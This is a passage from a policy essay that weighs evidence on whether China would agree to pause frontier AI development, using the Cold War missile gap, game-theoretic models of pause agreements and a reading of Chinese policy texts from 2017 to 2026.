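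That official is unnamed, and agencies sometimes miss things, as when the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years. But the burden of proof was on Altman. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was public, and very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticised the commission for relying on "threadbare evidence".

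### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the fullest case against the race story in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter. He argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, and then to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this conclusion and compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 opinion piece, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasted Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's longer-term development goals. He also fears that the story could become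 self-fulfilling if Beijing concludes that it is in a race and begins to compete.

One reply is that China may be pursuing AGI in ways Americans don't recognise. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that China is pursuing it "without looking like it", and quotes official text that encourages developers to explore pathways to AGI. The Chinese term translated as AGI is ambiguous, as we have seen, so that text alone can't settle whether China is pursuing it.

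Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that a false story can start a race. If he is right, an account of Chinese policy that was accurate in 2024 could be wrong by 2026. His account of who spread the story would still be right, but we could no longer use it to judge what Beijing was doing.

I think the most important reply for the pause debate is that a country can decline to race and still refuse to stop. *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes a podcaster who met scientists and investors in Beijing who were quietly confident that China would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is an anecdote, but the position is coherent, since a government might be content to follow closely and so not want to stop when it had nearly caught up. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence on whether China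 would accept limits on what its companies may build.

### Interests on the other side

People who say that China would pause, such as MIRI and other treaty campaigners, also have interests. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter of a pause says that the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, said that China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating". But a government can regulate AI heavily without slowing it down.

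Chinese officials gain from looking responsible, especially to developing countries, and from portraying export controls as the real obstacle to cooperation. State newspapers can't easily contradict these officials. Chinese companies would gain if only American companies slowed down.

Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that froze the current ranking of AI companies, because it is near the top. But the company gave something up when it delayed its own training run by six weeks. That is some evidence that its leaders believe what they say about the danger, though not evidence about what Beijing would do.

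Some critics of the race story also have a stake in the debate. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is by a writer who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, work that suffers when relations between the two countries worsen. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that, by Transformer's account, shaped Biden's policy of containing Chinese AI, so it has supported people on both sides of this argument.

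A speaker's interest in a claim weakens their testimony because they would probably say the same thing if it were false. Suppose an investor who profits from deregulation would say "China will never pause" with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.50 should raise it only to 0.53 after hearing the investor. If an analyst with nothing to gain would say it with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, hearing the analyst instead should raise it to 0.78. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier table. The investor's statement is still slight evidence for the claim. It would be evidence against the claim only if investors said such things more often when they were false.

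Evidence that others can check doesn't depend on the speaker's motives. If Altman had produced documents showing a Chinese Manhattan Project, his need for money wouldn't have mattered.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 10 ICBMs ready by mid-1959, 100 about a year after the first 10, and 500 within another year or two. The columnist Joseph Alsop published more alarming numbers in 1958. Senator Stuart Symington predicted thousands of Soviet missiles, drawing on figures from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

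| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop | 1,000 |
| August 1960 | US Air Force | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| August 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 10–25 launchers |

The September estimate came after Corona spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Historians usually put the real number of operational Soviet launchers at four, at a time when the United States had several dozen ICBMs.

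The August 1960 estimates of Soviet missile numbers closely matched each service's budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy were the most accurate, even though they also had an interest in the result. Knowing the services' motives would have helped an observer predict which way each estimate leaned, but not how many missiles there were.

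Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting in 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Eisenhower could not answer him fully without revealing what American spy planes had seen.

American analysts had few photographs of deployed Soviet missiles, so they relied largely on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. They wrongly assumed that Moscow would build missiles about as fast as it could, as many American planners would have done in its place. Soviet factories could have built the missiles, but the first Soviet ICBM was enormous, slow to fuel and expensive to base. Soviet leaders deployed only a handful, waited for a better design and put more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

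Americans then made the opposite mistake. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race and showed no sign of seeking a force as large as America's. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's forecasts in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974) and found that for much of the 1960s even the high ones usually fell short of what the Soviets built. McNamara thought more missiles would bring Moscow little benefit, and expected the Soviet leaders to agree.

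### Forecasts about Chinese AI

Schmidt has both overestimated and underestimated China's progress in AI. In November 2017 he said China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. Instead, an American company released ChatGPT in 2022, and Chinese developers spent the next year trying to match it. In May 2024 he said the United States was two or three years ahead, "which in my world is an eternity".

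Many others shared his view. According to Zhang (2026), belief in a "substantial and durable lead" prevailed in Washington for years. Some supporters of regulation also relied on it. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" (2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models lagged well behind, so the United States could regulate its own companies without handing China the lead.

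On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, and anyone could download R1 to check. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips.

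R1 disproved the idea that Chinese developers were years behind on every important measure, but many people then overcorrected. They repeated that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for under $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and excluded earlier research and chip purchases. Amodei wrote that month that V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was about what the usual fall in costs would predict. A later section covers the current gap.

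Few people changed their policy positions after R1. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, while Amodei said export controls now mattered even more. Later in 2025, Altman warned that the United States might be underestimating China and doubted that chip bans would work, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China’s AI surge*. He had a better case than in 2017 because by 2025 anyone could test the Chinese models.

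R1 showed what a Chinese company could build but not what the Chinese government wanted, just as the Soviet missile test of 1957 did not show how many missiles Khrushchev would order. Americans who assume that Beijing must be racing towards superintelligence, because Washington would in its position, are repeating the error of the missile gap. Campaigners who assume that Chinese leaders must fear superintelligence as much as the campaigners do are making an error closer to McNamara's. The argument that China would welcome a pause because it is behind also infers intention from capability. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1961 and kept building until it had caught up.

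## When refusing a pause is a state's best choice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when a state does best by refusing a pause. It also shows what evidence would distinguish the possible motives for a refusal from Beijing, though it can't determine which motive is the real one.

### Three games that end in the same refusal

Suppose two states each decide once whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome in three games. The numbers are invented, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

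| This state | Its rival | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Races | Pauses | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses | Races | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the assurance game, both states like a mutual pause best, but a state that pauses alone gets nothing. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected payoff is 4q from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Pausing is therefore the better choice only if q is more than two thirds. A government that thought its rival had a 60% chance of pausing would refuse, even though it would prefer that both pause.

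The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two payoffs, so racing alone is worth 4 and mutual pause is worth 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trust alone can't make pausing the better choice. But both states still prefer mutual pause to mutual racing, so both would sign a pact that someone could enforce. A penalty of 1.5 for racing alone would cut the 4 to 2.5 and turn the dilemma into an assurance game, although each state would then need to be 80% confident that the other would pause before pausing became the better choice.

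In deadlock, each state is also better off racing, whatever its rival does, and both prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause. Neither would therefore want a pact to pause, even if inspection could verify it perfectly.

The two states may have different payoffs. If one has the assurance payoffs and the other the deadlock payoffs, a mutual pause leaves the first state better off by 2 and the second worse off by 1. Assuming the units are comparable, the willing state could offer a concession worth between 1 and 2, such as access to chips, but it would still have to prevent the other from taking the concession and cheating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar trade, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between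 leader and laggard.

Any of these governments could truthfully say "we will not pause". In the assurance game, better evidence that the rival would stop could change its answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, enforceable penalties could change it. In deadlock, only a change in the payoffs would change it.

Taken at face value, Trump's September remarks describe deadlock, because if the danger isn't real, a mutual pause gives up benefits and prevents no harm. A president who believed that would reject even an agreement with perfect inspections, whatever Beijing did. But his remarks, too, may not reflect what he believes.

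### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

States would keep choosing whether to stay in a pause, and each could punish cheating by going back to racing. That threat can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Call the payoffs to racing alone, mutual pause and mutual racing T, R and P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, and let k be the number of periods before its rival detects cheating. A cheat gets T for k periods and then P for good, because the rival responds by racing permanently. A state that keeps the pact gets R throughout. Keeping it is at least as good as cheating if

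δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half, so payoffs at the time of detection must count at least half as much as payoffs today. This means δ must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.84 if it takes four.

If detection takes a year, most governments would pass this test on patience alone, since few care only half as much about next year as about this one. But δ must also include the chance that the contest is still going on by then. A government that saw a 60% chance of someone winning the race decisively within the year could give next year a weight of at most 0.40, so it would cheat. The same pact could therefore hold while decisive AI seemed ten years away and fail once it seemed close.

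An announced end date causes a separate problem. If both sides know which period is the last, neither can be punished for cheating in it, so both race. Restraint in the period before then earns no reward, so both race in that period too, and so on back to the first. An open-ended pause that the parties review regularly avoids this. But passing the test doesn't guarantee a pact, because two states that expect each other to race will still both race.

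### What changes the payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives a formula for telling the first two games apart. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and gets A, while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one's chance of coming first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

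A country that accelerates while its rival holds back expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in an assurance game (which the RAND report calls a coordination game) if it is smaller.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the expected gain is 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 3, each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. Given these payoffs, the probability needed is the expected gain divided by c, which is two thirds here. If c were 20, a 10% chance that the rival would hold back would be enough.

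Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw an optimistic conclusion from reasoning of this kind. They think the dangers of racing to superintelligence are so extreme that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But their conclusion follows only if the governments themselves believe in the danger. Much depends on the estimate of catastrophic risk, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, has sliders that let readers enter their own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a sequence of games could create conditions for cooperation.

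The RAND model can't produce deadlock, because both countries are always worse off by exactly c when they both accelerate than when they both stay at the baseline pace. The model's label for the race therefore can't count as evidence that both governments would welcome an enforceable pact. The model also represents a slowdown, which requires less of countries than a halt, because they still build AGI at the baseline pace.

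In a second version, countries also earn returns while they wait for AGI. Suppose c is 3 and a country earns 0.2 more per round by accelerating alone than by holding back with its rival. If both must keep one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is above one in six. Below that, the extra income outweighs the danger. So a government that thinks AGI is far off may refuse to slow down for ordinary commercial reasons, without believing in a race to superintelligence.

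*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the case for pessimism by modeling each economy's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that slows down for safety while the other races becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but that label requires both countries to prefer stopping together to advancing together, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. If both have capability m, each has security of (1 − ψ)m. When ψ is below 1, both would rather advance together, which is deadlock. They prefer joint restraint only if ψ is above 1 or if they also care about the danger from AI itself, which the formula leaves out.

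### Safety and information in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduces the model that much of this work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

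A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set at 1, so that abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
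|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

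In this model, every team must build AI and none can sign an agreement. The model explains why competition makes careful developers less careful, but it doesn't predict that they would reject an agreement that removed the competition.

States already know something about their own laboratories, so the relevant comparison for a pause is between private and shared information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that trade safety against performance in a race for a dangerous military technology. When information is shared in the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, shared information is less risky than private information, except in very decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly increases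 the chance of victory.

Sarah Kreps goes further in her essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security (2025)*, arguing that fast, visible progress towards AGI could be safer than a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities. The model by Emery-Xu and his colleagues supports her on visibility, but only while the race isn't too decisive, and many people who want a pause fear a decisive race. Inspectors who showed two governments that they were nearly level could make each more eager to break the agreement and race ahead, unless the agreement also limited what either could gain by doing so.

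### Being ahead or behind

Whether a lagging state is more willing to hold back depends on the model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the risks better. Deploying a more powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely. In the model, each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

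If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it takes the risk of using the technology, and the shared danger falls once it catches up. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* on the website of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, safety improvements can also partly or wholly cancel their own benefit, because a state that was holding back its most dangerous technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer.

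*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) directly models whether a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely, and derives how great the harm must be before a state pauses. The next table gives these thresholds for a contest in which the loser gets nothing and a small advantage matters a lot (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation).

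| State's chance of winning if both choose alike | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (leader) | Any | 1.0 |
| 50% (even race) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% (laggard) | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In an even race with a catastrophe cost of 2, each state would pause if it trusted the other and race if it didn't, as in the assurance game. If one state has a 90% chance of winning and the catastrophe cost is still 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, each regardless of what the other does. Roussel and his colleagues call this "subversion". It contradicts the campaigners' argument that China has more reason to pause because it is losing.

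In this model, the laggard races because pausing leaves it almost certain to lose. Even during a mutual pause, both sides keep developing superintelligence at the highest level of safety, and one of them still wins. A halt that froze development would spare the laggard that defeat, so the model probably understates how attractive such a halt would be.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium. The preprint argues that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but its evidence is mostly American polls, an executive order that Trump has since revoked, and summits and safety institutes set up by the United States, Britain and other governments. This evidence gives little indication of what numbers Beijing would use.

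### Pacts that shift future power

A state can also reject a fair agreement because it expects the other side to be stronger later. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) describes this as a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a settlement to a fight, but if one is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones. The other state may then prefer to fight now, while its chances are better.

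An example with invented numbers shows how this could prevent a pause. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 1. The leader currently has a 70% chance of winning, so its expected payoff from racing is 6 and the laggard's is 2. Both would do better under a pause agreement worth 6.5 to the leader and 3.5 to the laggard.

Suppose the laggard builds chip factories during the pause and raises its own chance of winning to 80%. It would expect 7 from restarting the race, twice what the pact gives it, and the leader would expect only 1. If the leader foresees this, it refuses to sign today, even though it would do better under a pact that both sides kept. Washington could worry about Chinese chip-making, and Beijing could worry that American export controls would weaken it while it waited. Each would then refuse because it expected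 the pact to weaken its position, whether or not the other side planned to cheat.

Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) explains why such fears are hard to calm. The steps one state takes to protect itself can make another less secure, especially when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A data centre can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks, and a country that kept building data centres during a pause might be serving customers or preparing to break the pause. In the same essay collection as Kreps, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival's AI would soon neutralise its own nuclear weapons.

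In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a shift in power that happens during the pause itself. Both countries stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind, and if it began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it began after a year of honest pausing, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between their models would be unchanged. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a secret programme and respond.

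In Gan's model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from racing alone, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 from pausing alone. A 32% chance that the rival finds out in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country caught cheating gets only 1.0. Keeping the chance at that level costs more as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the pact could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, they would never sign.

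These months are not forecasts, since Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In his simulation, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still reach the most advanced AI second, so his result holds only if a temporary lead is worth having in itself. But it shows how a government could sincerely join a pause and refuse to renew it two years later, even though its goals had not changed.

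If the leader fears growing stocks of chips, a pact could limit chips as well as models. In Gan's example, the pact lasts 19 months if compute doubles every six months and 11 months if it doubles every three, so slower growth should make it last longer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* suggests comparing agreements by how much defecting first improves a country's chance of winning. An agreement that only lets each side watch the other may look unstable by that test, because a country could leave suddenly with all its chips still working.

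### Whether a state has payoffs at all

All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Roussel and his colleagues concede that each country has "nested games" inside it, and that an American party trying to hold the presidency may neglect the nation's long-term interest. Abraham and her colleagues note that firms and researchers have their own races, but in their model governments direct the pace.

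The objection is right that someone who says China "is in a prisoner's dilemma" needs to say whose payoffs those are. A security ministry might have deadlock payoffs while a science ministry has assurance payoffs, and China's choice would depend on which ministry the leader listened to or which could block a deal. In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), Robert Putnam argued that an international agreement has to satisfy both the foreign government and the groups at home that can prevent ratification. A country might therefore refuse a pause that most of its officials wanted, or accept one that its generals opposed.

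A government's payoffs also change. A shock like the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down, could raise the government's estimate of the danger (c in the RAND formula) and move it from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If its leader came to see AI as the key to winning a war, the government would move toward a prisoner's dilemma instead.

But whoever makes the decision still has to weigh what the rival will do, so the thresholds still apply. Domestic politics is one more reason to doubt that the rival will keep a pause. Suppose Beijing had the assurance payoffs and was 90% sure that the present American administration would keep a pause, but thought there was only a 60% chance that the next one would. It would then be only 54% confident that the pause would last through both, which is less than the two thirds it needs, so it would refuse even though it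 trusted the present administration. Washington would have to make the same calculation about a Chinese leader who can reverse a policy without consulting a legislature.

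## What China's leaders want from AI

Those thresholds depend on what a government hopes to gain from advanced AI and how dangerous it thinks AI is. Observers have to infer Beijing's views on both from public texts, which differ widely in authority.

### How to rank Chinese sources

Foreign commentators often quote anyone from Xi Jinping to a start-up founder as speaking for "China". The table ranks the main kinds of source by how much weight Chinese officials have to give them.

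| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and Party decisions | The direction all officials must follow | The private debate, or what Xi would accept from Washington |
| State Council plans and opinions | Priorities and deadlines | Whether companies and provinces will meet them |
| Ministry and standards papers | How officials interpret a slogan, and how much money they put behind it | The leaders' own beliefs |
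| Party newspapers and journals | How the Party explains a new phrase, and what people may discuss | Whether a given article is policy |
| Scholars | Ideas that reach the leaders | Whether the leaders agree |
| Company executives | What companies are trying to build, and what the state tolerates | What the state wants |

The most authoritative texts are often the least specific. Xi's most substantive remarks on AI used to come from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders. Outsiders saw only summaries of these remarks, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

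Xi's speech was public and aimed partly at foreigners. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from the same week, Jordan Schneider compared it to Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, which also promised openness. Within weeks of Davos, China began a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. Schneider's colleague Irene Zhang thought Xi's July speech set a general direction and that regulators would have to work out the details.

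Scholars matter most when they brief the leaders. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, which Qian treats as the most direct case of a scientist interested in AGI reaching China's top leaders. The briefing shows that the leaders heard him. Executives have investors to impress. For example, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai), described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company's stock-market listing.

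### The main texts, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) translates it. The initial funding was modest, with $300 million for the "megaproject" that followed, spread over dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic.

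Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. At its second session on AI, in April 2025, he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", as translated in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He also told officials at that session to keep AI development "application-oriented" (突出應用導向), according to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but the Jamestown article does not quote that phrase.

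The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 are mostly about applications. They set adoption targets for AI devices, agents and applications of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati reads these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, since nobody could enforce them as quotas. The opinions still use sweeping language about AI, which is to "drive a revolutionary leap in productive forces", and they envisage "AI-native enterprises" and AI models built for scientific research.

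Premier Li Qiang held a State Council study session on AI Plus in February 2026. According to a Hong Kong report by 黃 (2026), *【ＡＩ】李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用*, he called for large-scale commercial use of AI, but also for early positioning on new technologies and new technical paths.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, against six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan. One passage encourages work on several kinds of AI, including robots and agents, and tells researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (Qian's translation). Neither the plan's executive summary nor the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, mentions AGI.

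In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and didn't mention AGI (Xi, *Full text*, official English version, 2026). He wanted AI to be "always under human control" and asked for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also said China was making sure "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Two weeks later the Politburo again called for deeper work on AI Plus and for new forms of the "smart economy" (界面新闻, *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态*, 2026).

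### AGI or general-purpose AI

The Chinese term in the plan, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". The Politburo first used it at a meeting in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Lower-ranking sources help show what officials took it to mean. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article referred to the meeting and contrasted this kind of AI with specialised AI, which suggests the term meant systems that can do many tasks, not necessarily ones that match people. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, which ChinaTalk's sceptic considers negligible compared with American clusters.

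Qian thinks the old, modest reading of 通用人工智能 no longer works. In the sentence after the one on AGI, the drafters call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to advance in parallel, so they apparently meant something else by 通用人工智能. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, still translates it as "general-purpose AI" and takes the word "pathways" to mean a goal some years off.

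Qian's argument shows that the planners meant something beyond today's models, but not that they meant a system that would decide the contest between great powers. The plan also uses a weaker verb for AGI. In Qian's translation, the plan is to "explore" pathways to AGI but to "promote" the models that businesses can use now.

### The case that Beijing mainly wants AI in use

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Kyle Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh all think Beijing's top priority is to spread AI through the economy. In "Does China care about AGI?", published in High Capacity, Chan describes Washington's "race to the bomb" thinking, in which the first country to reach AGI upends the balance of power. He contrasts this with what he calls the "missing AGI" in Chinese policy.

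China's domestic problems make this a plausible aim. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) lists a shrinking and ageing population, youth unemployment of 19% and weak consumer demand. Robots and productivity software could help with the population problem within a few years, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Arcesati says China's leaders treat AI as a cure for nearly everything, from ageing to climate change.

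After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect China's own chip-makers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. This is the best evidence of what China's leaders want, because a government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought that everything depended on getting there first, would probably have bought every chip it could. Schneider similarly concluded that a country with longer timelines can wait for its own industry to develop. But Beijing might instead have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again just as Chinese companies came to rely on it. Arcesati also reports that officials let companies use some foreign chips for their most advanced work.

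### The case that AGI is central to state strategy

The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing pursues AGI and wide deployment together, and that each helps the other. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research brings control over the technology. Its evidence starts with the 2017 plan, which listed theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research goals. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Shanghai followed with programmes of their own.

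These institutions show that the Chinese state has some interest in AGI. But the local programmes use the same ambiguous term, and Beijing's measures apply it to medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Jamestown's argument about the AI Plus opinions is weaker. It concludes that the State Council made "applied AGI" a benchmark for national modernisation, but none of the phrases it quotes from the opinions contains the term. They refer to agents, large models and an "intelligent economy".

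*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), goes further and calls AGI China's "national goal". It describes how two state-backed research groups are using the city of Wuhan as a test bed. One group, which includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, supplies AI to the city's factories and laboratories. The other, led by Peking University, is building a "large-scale social simulator" from data on individuals, groups and public services. The groups' researchers hope that AI that learns from a real city and acts in it will develop into AGI.

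Through the Wuhan project, the state funds a route to AGI that American companies mostly neglect, but the project is small. The city's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. One Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs at roughly one petaflop. If the Wuhan figure uses the same measure, the centre was equivalent to about 400 of those chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The forecast for all of Wuhan's computing centres in 2025 was 30 exaflops, or about 30,000 chips on the same assumption. The simulator's declared uses, which include monitoring how people move through the city, fit the goal of better social control at least as well as the goal of superintelligence.

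A September 2026 article in The Wire China called it a "misconception" to infer from Beijing's focus on deployment that China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is close and will transform everything. The article cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, strong new models that had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't working at the frontier. The models disprove that view of the laboratories, but like DeepSeek's R1, they are weaker evidence of what the government wants.

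The two sides disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. The Chinese state has funded AGI research since at least 2020, but there is little sign that it has organised its AI policy around reaching AGI first. Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the texts better than either headline. Beijing's interest in AGI has gradually grown since 2017, however, so a description from 2023 would already be out of date.

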